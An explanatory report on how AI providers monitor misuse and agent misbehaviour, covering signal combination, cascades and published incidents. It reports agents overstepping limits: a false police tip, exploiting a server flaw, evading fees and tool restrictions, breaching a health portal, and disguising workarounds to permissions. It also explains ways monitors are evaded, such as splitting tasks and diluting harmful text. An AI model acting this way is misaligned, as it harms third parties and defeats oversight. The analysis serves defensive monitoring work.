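
Each r is the probability of the event for a malicious account divided by its probability for a legitimate one, both given the account's earlier events. Suppose one account in 1,000 is preparing a break-in. A request to list a network's machines is three times as likely from such an account as from a legitimate one, a question about known flaws is four times as likely, and a request for a program that tests for a flaw is ten times as likely. Any one of these requests alone would leave the probability of a break-in at 1% or less. Together they multiply the odds by 120 and raise the probability to 11%, which may be enough to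 warrant human review.

This assumes that the requests are independent, and they probably aren't. An administrator who lists the machines on a network often goes on to look for flaws, because both are part of the same job. If the second and third ratios fall to 1.5 and 2 for this reason, the probability is only 0.9%. A monitor that ignores this dependence would greatly overestimate the probability for administrators.

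Multiplying ratios also requires someone to name the events in advance. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a more flexible method that Anthropic introduced when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a *click farm*, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements, and only the overall pattern of requests distinguishes the two.

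The system first uses a model to summarize each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads up to several hundred summaries, usually from the same user, and writes a report on the pattern. The report cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. The instructions list known kinds of harm but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. As a result, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

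Human reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures don't measure how many abusive users the system catches. At that accuracy, a report on 100 interactions would include about four unreliable summaries, so reviewers have good reason to read the original interactions before they ban anyone. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole users highly reliable in practice but gave no recall or precision for them.

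If a monitor follows only one account, a person can evade it by opening many. Clio helped with this problem because it groups conversations by meaning, regardless of who wrote them. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

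This work requires a link between the text and the account. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that the company uses a separate version of Clio for safety, whose results a few staff can trace to individual accounts. The ordinary version discards groups with too few users, which protects privacy but would also hide a small group of abusers.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. These reports show that the company acts on what it finds, but they can't be used to calculate recall because nobody knows how many abusive accounts are still active.

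### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has applied session-level monitoring to its staff's coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It checks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or the company's security rules, assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level, and sends the case to human reviewers.

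The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

This monitor reads both inputs (users' messages and tool results) and outputs (the agent's written reasoning and tool calls). The deployment setting also provides context before the monitor reads anything, because all users work for OpenAI and are subject to the same company rules. Unusual actions are much easier to recognize there than in a public product, where the monitor would have little information about users or their permissions. We therefore can't tell from the results how much each kind of evidence contributed, or how well the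 monitor would work in a public product.

It is also hard to tell how much misbehavior the monitor misses, and OpenAI says it can't yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, plus others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees are most likely to report conduct that is easy to notice. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI considers that test easier in several ways than real use.

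The 0.1% of sessions that the monitor did not cover may matter more than their number suggests, because they come mainly from custom or local setups, where an agent could easily behave differently. The monitor raised about one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions it reviewed. If there were 20 million sessions in total, 20,000 would be uncovered, and at the same rate the company would have missed about one moderate alert.

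Most of the behavior the monitor flagged came from agents that tried too hard to finish a task. In one case, an agent that lacked permission for an action tried several ways around the restriction, and disguised what it was doing, before settling on a compliant approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording them made such cases less common but did not eliminate them. The monitor reviews sessions after they end, so it could help OpenAI correct the instructions but could not have stopped the attempts.

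## Which signals revealed recorded AI incidents

OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reviews each session within half an hour of its end, but many AI incidents are discovered weeks or months later. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it can be to determine which signal revealed an incident. In two cases a model did something nobody had asked for, and in the other two people misused a model.

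### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real homicide. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website had no description of the perpetrator, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

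The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not all form submissions. A monitor that checked the model's actions against this list could easily have allowed the false tip to the police, unless it counted the tip as destructive.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. (A note in Anthropic's report gives October 8, when the two sides met.) The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was mainly a failure of detection, because 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to police passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Quicker reporting could have shortened it by at most nine days.

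Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic found the problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The news coverage doesn't identify what led the reviewers to this run.

A police filter had already marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. This limited the harm but alerted nobody to the model's behavior. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them.

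A monitor that read both the webpage and the completed form could have detected, before the model submitted anything, that the "description" didn't exist. A rule against sending forms to police websites would also have worked if it recognized the site. The address ends in .com, so a rule that checked for .gov addresses would have missed it.

### Ordinary tasks, unusual methods

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using URL shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

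In one case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

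A prompt classifier would have had little to flag, because nobody had asked for an attack. *Investigating unintended model actions* attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip seems to have had a different cause. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task, but says this view may change.

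Persistence might show up in telemetry, since a refused or failed request often comes just before the workaround. But agents run into errors constantly and usually try something harmless next, so an engineer would have to read the next command to tell whether it was harmless.

According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks some of these failures might not have happened if the test instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. Anthropic also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it doesn't plan to rely on instructions alone.

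### Would internet access have marked these runs as risky?

All of these runs had live internet access, and none of the harm could have happened without it. A monitor that flagged internet access would therefore have caught them all. But its precision would have been very low, judging by the search Anthropic did after the security tests in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

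Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but no others as severe.

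The signal flagged 2.3 million transcripts for every incident, so raising an alarm for each flagged transcript would have been useless. But it was valuable as a filter because it cut the number of transcripts Claude had to read by a factor of about 52.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned much more from internet access about its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The sample is small, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

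The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's figure covers any unsanctioned action while Anthropic searched for severe incidents. Still, the gap is so wide that the kind of task probably explains much of it. A model told to break into something, with a route to the outside world and no safeguards, is a far greater risk than one looking up a fact.

A limit monitor for internet access would also not have helped in AISI's tests or the Philadelphia run, because both were supposed to have internet access. Such a monitor catches only connections that shouldn't exist, as in the misconfigured tests.

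Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these." Like California's freeway ban for Waymo, this rule is easy to enforce but also stops all the runs that would have gone well. The decision implies that Anthropic doesn't yet trust its monitors to pick out the bad runs in time, but not that internet access is a good predictor of misbehavior. Limiting a poor predictor can still be sensible if the harm is impossible without it and the operator can manage without it for a while.

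Anthropic can't suspend web access everywhere, because customers' agents still need it. The suspension covers evaluations but not internal use, such as the statistics project. The company is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It has also built tooling that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. This test is weak because the engineers knew the cases in advance, and a tool that blocked every web request would also have passed. The false alarm rate on ordinary work would be more informative.

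### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

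These dates put the delay before disclosure at between 63 and 121 days. They don't show when OpenAI detected the breach. If its staff noticed it in June, the monitoring worked and the company was slow to report it. If they noticed it in September, the monitoring failed for months and the reporting may have been prompt. A better monitor would help only in the second case. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth, or what signal alerted OpenAI.

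The agent's exact instructions are also unclear. Сизов describes a broader group of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, while searching for information. If the Medicare agent had a similar task, its prompt probably looked as harmless as the prompts in Anthropic's cases.

The web addresses in the agent's tool calls would have shown that it was visiting a government health portal. That is weak evidence of misbehavior, because an agent collecting health statistics has good reason to go there. The contents of the requests would have been stronger evidence, since breaking in usually requires requests that an ordinary visitor would not send. The portal's logs should have contained those requests too, but the government apparently didn't notice the breach until it was told.

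### An espionage campaign made of routine requests

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

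The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company and were running defensive tests. They also split the work into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. A classifier that read one task at a time would have had trouble telling these tasks from legitimate ones, as with the network scan, because real security testers send similar requests.

Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. "Sustained" could refer to the volume of requests, which is context, or to what the requests were doing together, which a monitor can learn only from their content. The difference matters because volume alone is a poor sign of misuse. Coding agents doing honest work also send requests much faster than people can type.

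A baseline monitor could also have made an error by relying on the operators' story. An attack on thirty organizations would be very unusual for an accounting department, but a security company might well test thirty clients. If the monitor had taken the customer type from the prompt, it would have compared the campaign with normal security work, because the operators were posing as security professionals. A verified account type would have prevented this mistake.

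Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organizations. It published its report two months after the detection. Some of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic detected the group, but nobody can calculate how long the group went unnoticed without a date for its first malicious request.

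### A user who described the operation

A single prompt is sometimes enough to reveal misuse. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against critics of the Chinese government, including dissidents abroad.

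Account telemetry would have been little help, because people commonly use chatbots to edit reports, and the number and timing of the requests needn't have been unusual. The requests were suspicious because their text described the operations in detail.

Even so, the text didn't prove that the operations were real, because a novelist or a journalist could ask for edits to a similar document. The prompts gave OpenAI's investigators a reason to compare the user's descriptions with events outside the chat. For example, one report described an effort to fake a dissident's death, and false rumors of that person's death had spread online in 2023. This outside evidence made an innocent explanation much less likely.

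OpenAI banned the account. It is unclear whether OpenAI first noticed it through a classifier, the model's refusal or a human investigator, or how long detection took. The refusal was an obvious opportunity to detect the misuse, because the model refused a request for political manipulation before the user had mentioned any completed operation. However, models refuse many requests from curious or careless people, so a provider couldn't investigate every refusal.

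### What published cases leave out

| Case | What the model was asked to do | Context available | What revealed the case | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Try example tasks on random webpages | Live internet access | A review of past activity (exact signal unclear) | 72 days |
| Medicare portal | Unclear, possibly find information | Tool calls and any errors | Unclear | Unclear (government told after 63 to 121 days) |
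| Espionage campaign | Small technical tasks, described as defensive testing | Volume and duration of activity | Sustained activity | Unclear (no start date) |
| Covert operations | Plan a smear campaign and edit status reports | Ordinary account records | Content of the prompts, supported by outside evidence | Unclear |

The number of entries for each kind of signal in the fourth column doesn't show which kind works better. Recall depends on how many failures a monitor misses, and published cases contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The table includes the user who carelessly described covert operations to ChatGPT, but it would not include a more careful official who wrote the reports without ChatGPT.

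Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to become public. Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco intersections in plain view during the blackout, while the false tip sat in a spam folder for months. Near misses get even less attention. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside system.

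A company that finds an incident must also decide whether to publish it. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosures in October but said they showed the need for independent verification.

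Anthropic missed a security incident in its first search for them because the scan didn't cover the relevant transcripts. The scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts where Anthropic hadn't realized the model had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

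The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again, which is reassuring but doesn't establish high recall. If each incident had an independent 80% chance of being found, a scan would find all four 41% of the time, and with a 50% chance it would still find all four 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

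Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts wouldn't solve the problem either, because if severe incidents are about as rare as four in 481 million, a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly contain none. An operator can instead plant artificial incidents and count how many the monitor catches, but the result applies to real incidents only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them.

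## Combining context and input signals

A signal that is too weak to raise alarms by itself, such as live internet access in Anthropic's transcript search, can still be useful if an operator combines it with a better one. The operator can raise an alarm when either monitor does, or only when both do. The operator can also use the context to set the input monitor's threshold, or engineers can train one model on both kinds of signal. In a *cascade*, a monitor that uses few resources selects which cases get a more resource-intensive review.

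### Either alarm or both

Suppose a provider handles a million requests, of which 100 are bad. Its input monitor flags 90% of the bad requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Its context monitor flags 60% of the bad requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that among bad requests, and separately among harmless ones, an alarm from one monitor doesn't change the chance of an alarm from the other.

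If the provider acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, recall is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and the false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%. If it acts when either monitor raises an alarm, it misses a bad request only when both monitors miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96%. The false alarm rate is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95%.

| Rule | Bad requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
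| Input monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| Context monitor alone | 60 | 49,995 | 0.12% |
| Both | 54 | 500 | 9.7% |
| Either | 96 | 59,494 | 0.16% |

Even for the input monitor, 99% of alarms are false, because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every bad one. Requiring both alarms raises precision elevenfold but misses 36 of the 90 bad requests that the input monitor caught. Accepting either alarm catches six more bad requests than the input monitor alone, but adds over 8,000 false alarms for each of the six. That can still be the right choice when a false alarm does little harm. The German drone's safety switch worked this way, discarding an image if either the flight-limit check or the image check failed.

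The same results follow from multiplying likelihood ratios. A monitor's ratio for an alarm is its recall divided by its false alarm rate, which is 90 for the input monitor and 12 for the context monitor. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so after both alarms:

odds = (1 / 9,999) × 90 × 12 = 0.108

This is a probability of 9.7%, as in the table. The absence of an alarm also has a ratio, which for the input monitor is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.10. If only the context monitor raises an alarm, the combined ratio is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2, so the request is barely more likely to be bad than one picked at random. The "either" rule creates a lot of work for reviewers because it sends them almost 50,000 such requests.

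### When monitors share errors

Real monitors often make the same mistakes. If the context monitor uses a task category that software inferred from the conversation, for example, security jargon could set off both monitors. *Covariance*, written c, measures this overlap. It is the share of cases in which both monitors raise an alarm, minus the share expected if they were independent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas equivalent to these for two monitors with recalls r₁ and r₂:

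recall of "both" = r₁r₂ + c

recall of "either" = 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c]

The formulas also work for false alarm rates, with a separate c for harmless cases. The largest possible c is the smaller of the two rates minus their product, according to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. In the worked example, this maximum is 0.06 for bad requests and 0.0095 for harmless ones.

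| Overlap | "Both": caught | "Both": false alarms | "Either": caught | "Either": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 500 | 96 | 59,494 |
| Half the maximum | 57 | 5,249 | 93 | 54,745 |
| Maximum | 60 | 9,999 | 90 | 49,995 |

With maximum overlap, the provider would do better to turn off the context monitor. The input monitor alone catches 90 bad requests with 9,999 false alarms, and neither rule for combining the two monitors does as well.

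Requiring both alarms loses much of its benefit if the monitors' false alarms are even slightly correlated. A correlation of 0.05 between their alarms on harmless requests would raise the number of false alarms from 500 to about 1,580. After an input alarm, the context monitor's ratio would fall from 12 to 3.8.

Two false alarms on the same harmless request lead to only one review, so this kind of overlap helps the "either" rule a little. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that this rule has its highest recall when tests tend to miss different cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of coronavirus tests. An antibody test can take weeks to turn positive, and by then a PCR test for the virus itself is likely to be negative.

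### A threshold that depends on context

A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because it treats a score just above the threshold like an extreme one. The provider can instead keep the input monitor's score and raise an alarm when:

(odds that a request in this context is bad) × L(score) > k

L(score) is the score's frequency among bad requests divided by its frequency among harmless ones, and k sets how many alarms the provider gets. In the example, the context monitor flags 50,055 requests, of which 60 are bad, compared with 40 of the other 949,945. The odds that a request is bad are therefore 28.5 times as high if it is flagged, so a flagged request needs much weaker evidence from the input to raise an alarm.

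To put numbers on this, assume that the input scores of bad and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The provider could then catch this many bad requests at each number of false alarms:

| False alarms | Yes-or-no rule | Input monitor alone, threshold moved | Threshold depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54 ("both") | 62 | 73 |
| 9,999 | 90 (input alarm only) | 90 | 94 |
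| 59,494 | 96 ("either") | 98 | 99 |

Adjusting the input monitor's threshold, even without using context, works better than either yes-or-no combination. Letting the threshold depend on context works better still. If the provider accepts 90 catches, this method produces about 4,600 false alarms instead of 9,999.

These figures depend on the bell curves, which imply that a strict enough threshold separates bad requests from nearly all harmless ones. No threshold could separate harmful network scans from harmless ones if the requests are worded identically, because they all get the same input score.

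### One model or two

A single model trained on both kinds of signal can learn combinations of them that nobody thought to specify. In the worked example, it would do no better than the context-dependent threshold, because the two signals are independent and the context signal is only yes or no.

Such a model needs labeled failures, and this provider has only 100 in a million requests. The labels can also be biased. If reviewers check only the requests that set off both monitors, all 54 failures they find will come from accounts the context monitor flagged. A model trained on those labels would learn that other accounts never misbehave.

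Engineers can also train a separate model for each signal and average their outputs, which is called *late fusion*. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, considers both approaches for cars. One network over all signals needs less computing, but it may learn to rely on the best signal and ignore the rest. With separate models, engineers can add a new signal without retraining the existing models and can check which signal caused an alarm. Kuhn chose separate models for these reasons.

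### Vehicle state and camera images

Kuhn's experiments, though now old, directly compared two signals and their combination. BMW supplied recordings of prototype cars that drove themselves around Munich with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn counted each *disengagement*, when the car returned control or the driver took it, as a failure. He used the ten seconds before each of 2,624 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second stretches of successful driving.

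One model used the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration in two directions and turning rate. Another used camera images, and a third used the car's planned path. The combined monitor averaged the failure probabilities from all three.

| Signals | AUC | Accuracy | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 0.852 | 78.8% | 3.8 ms |
| Camera images | 0.915 | 85.1% | 59.5 ms |
| State and images | 0.953 | 88.2% | 63.3 ms |
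| State, images and planned path | 0.956 | 89.1% | 69.2 ms |

Adding the vehicle's state to the images cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8.5% to 4.7%. This reduction was smaller than the two-thirds in the Belgian card data, but it took under 4 milliseconds of extra computing. Adding the planned path as well helped very little. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* that the first two signals complement each other because the images show difficult places, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead, while the vehicle's state shows sudden braking or swerving just before a failure.

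Vehicle state reflects both the car's circumstances, which affect its speed, and the car's own response to trouble, such as braking. In these recordings, the cars began to slow about six seconds before a disengagement. The successful stretches were also sampled at random, and the cars drove considerably faster in them on average, so a monitor could have scored well partly by distinguishing open roads from busy streets.

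Half of the test cases were failures, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in ordinary driving. The full monitor caught over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate just under 15%. If that rate applied to every ten seconds of uneventful driving, the driver would get a false warning about once a minute.

No newer work on driving monitors repeats this exact comparison, but in 2026 Advani tested whether a monitor that uses a planning model's outputs and the car's circumstances improves when it also uses the model's internals. The monitor without internals predicted large planning errors better than the probe did. Adding the internals lowered its AUROC from 0.924 to 0.917. The internals also brought no statistically clear gain for the other types of failure where Advani tried the combination.

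Whether the probe appeared useful depended on the baseline. On a broader measure that also counted collisions, the probe scored 0.844. It beat a monitor that used the car's motion and driving command (0.753) and one that used the planned path and command (0.815), but scored below one that used all three (0.900). An engineer who had compared the probe only with the weaker monitors would have concluded that internals were worth using.

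Advani also found a score that came mostly from context. The driving command alone predicted errors in the car's final direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where a warning would be most useful, every monitor performed close to chance.

### Cascades

Kramár and colleagues trace cascades back to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a cheap first layer rejected most of the image so that slower layers could concentrate on the rest. The average cost per case is:

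cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses per case, and e is the share of cases that the first stage passes on. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade with a screening classifier about a third the size of the main one, which passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per case, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and screening accounts for 77% of it. Their later probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, which lowers the total to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction they report and shows that the first stage's compute can matter more than how much it filters out.

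If the provider in the worked example runs its monitors one after the other, it catches the same 54 bad requests in either order. With the context monitor first, the input monitor has to read only 50,055 requests instead of a million. This saves a lot of computation if the context monitor is a database lookup and the input monitor is a large language model. But however accurate the input monitor is, the provider can't catch more than the 60 bad requests that the context monitor passes on.

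One way to raise that ceiling is to let the first stage decide only the clear cases, both good and bad, and send the uncertain ones to the next stage, as Google's misuse probe does. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same arrangement in medicine, where it is called "believe the extreme".

The second stage must also make different mistakes from the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates that the second stage's likelihood ratio falls to 1 as the two stages' errors become fully shared. At that point, the second stage adds only delay. The paper warns of this when both stages are the same model with different prompts.

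### Giving a monitor more information

A single monitor can also receive the additional information directly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The later request to send that report looks harmless because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

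Their monitor records where each file's contents came from and compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction. On 80 violations of this kind, it had a recall of 86.2%. Removing each type of information made it worse:

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All information | 86.2% | 4.2% |
| Without the links between files | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Without the user's restriction | 37.5% | 12.5% |
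| Without the record of earlier steps | 20.0% | 2.5% |

The monitor needed both the restriction, which is input because the user states it in the task, and the record of earlier steps, which is largely telemetry. When some of the telemetry was missing, its recall fell to 63.8%, and agents finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks under a policy of blocking every case the monitor couldn't judge. The tests were small and scripted, but the differences are large.

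Extra information doesn't always help a monitor. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gave language-model monitors a structured summary of an agent's behavior and the evidence for it. Most improved, but the benefit varied between monitors and tasks. Some became better at finding the relevant evidence but worse at interpreting the agent's decision.

Harmless text around a harmful passage can make safety classifiers miss it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of safety classifiers on harmful passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 76% when the whole text was 256 words long to 25% when it was 32,768 words long. When repeated copies of the harmful passage made up the same length, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution caused most of the loss. The classifiers varied widely, with recall falling from 84% to 69% for one and from 86%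 to almost zero for another.

An account's history is usually relevant, unlike this padding, which was chosen to be irrelevant. The result is still a reason to give a monitor a few short facts, such as a verified account type and a count of recent scans, instead of a month of logs. Splitting long text into chunks also helped in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Some violations can't be identified from a single run, no matter how much information the monitor has about it. Suppose an agent may use a medical file to book appointments but not to write to an employer, and it tells the employer that the user is busy on Tuesday. To find out whether that message depended on the file, someone has to run the agent again without the file and compare the results. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that a monitor limited to one run can't enforce such a rule without false alarms. The options are to review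 those false alarms, audit samples from different contexts afterwards, or do the extra runs.

### What the designs cost

Computation is often the smallest problem with adding context. Hossain and colleagues' monitor took a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no extra calls to a language model. Delay is a bigger problem for context that builds up over time, because a monitor can't detect a sustained campaign from the first request alone.

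The loss of privacy is harder to measure. To build a baseline for an account, the provider has to keep records of what people did, when and from where, and most of these records concern people who did nothing wrong. But context isn't always more intrusive than content. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that a model using facts such as an account's history identified bots about as well as one that also used a sampled post and the user's biography. When language models rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones, a text classifier performed much worse, but the history model did not. A platform with similar results could leave its users' posts out of bot detection.

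Using context also leads to unequal treatment. With the context-dependent threshold and about 10,000 false alarms, an honest user in the flagged group has a 6.4% chance of a false alarm on each request, versus 0.7% for other honest users. Applying the same threshold to everyone would catch 90 bad requests instead of 94. Catching four more may justify extra checks on accounts that haven't completed a verification open to anyone, but it is a much weaker justification when the context is a user's country or age, which the user can't change to avoid suspicion.

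Someone also has to understand the alarms. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
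| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information led to safer decisions but more than doubled the time they took. Arranging the same facts better seems to have made decisions both safer and faster, although with 20 people per display, the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. At 33 seconds each, the 10,089 alarms from the input monitor would take about 93 hours to review, and the 59,590 from the "either" rule would take about 550 hours.

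### Measuring what a second monitor adds

To test the combination fairly, the evaluator ranks requests with the first monitor alone and then with the combination. Because reviewers' time is limited, the evaluator sends them the same number of requests from the top of each list, then counts the failures that appear in only one of the two groups.

With a limit of 10,089 reviews, the input monitor finds 90 bad requests and the context-dependent threshold finds 94. The "either" rule would have a higher recall, 96%, if reviewers could check every alarm, but it raises six times as many alarms as they can handle. If they picked alarms at random, they would find about 16 bad requests.

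A gain from 90 to 94 is hard to confirm. The combination would find about five failures that the input monitor misses, and miss one that the input monitor finds. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. With twice as many failures and a split of ten to two, it would occur 4% of the time. An operator with few known failures may be unable to tell whether a second monitor is worth adding.

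The number of alarms that only the second monitor raises doesn't show how much it adds unless someone has checked that those alarms are correct. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a word list with a moderation model's harassment labels on 1.5 million user messages. Of the messages that at least one of them flagged, only 7% were flagged by both. But when the researchers audited the word list's hate category, they found that only 1.3% of its flags were correct.

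The evaluator also has to run both monitors on the same cases. In a cascade, the second monitor processes only the cases that the first passes on, and Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from such data are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for this selection. To avoid this bias, a provider can run the second monitor on all traffic for a few weeks without acting on its alarms, then have reviewers check a sample of its alarms on cases that the first monitor did not pass on.
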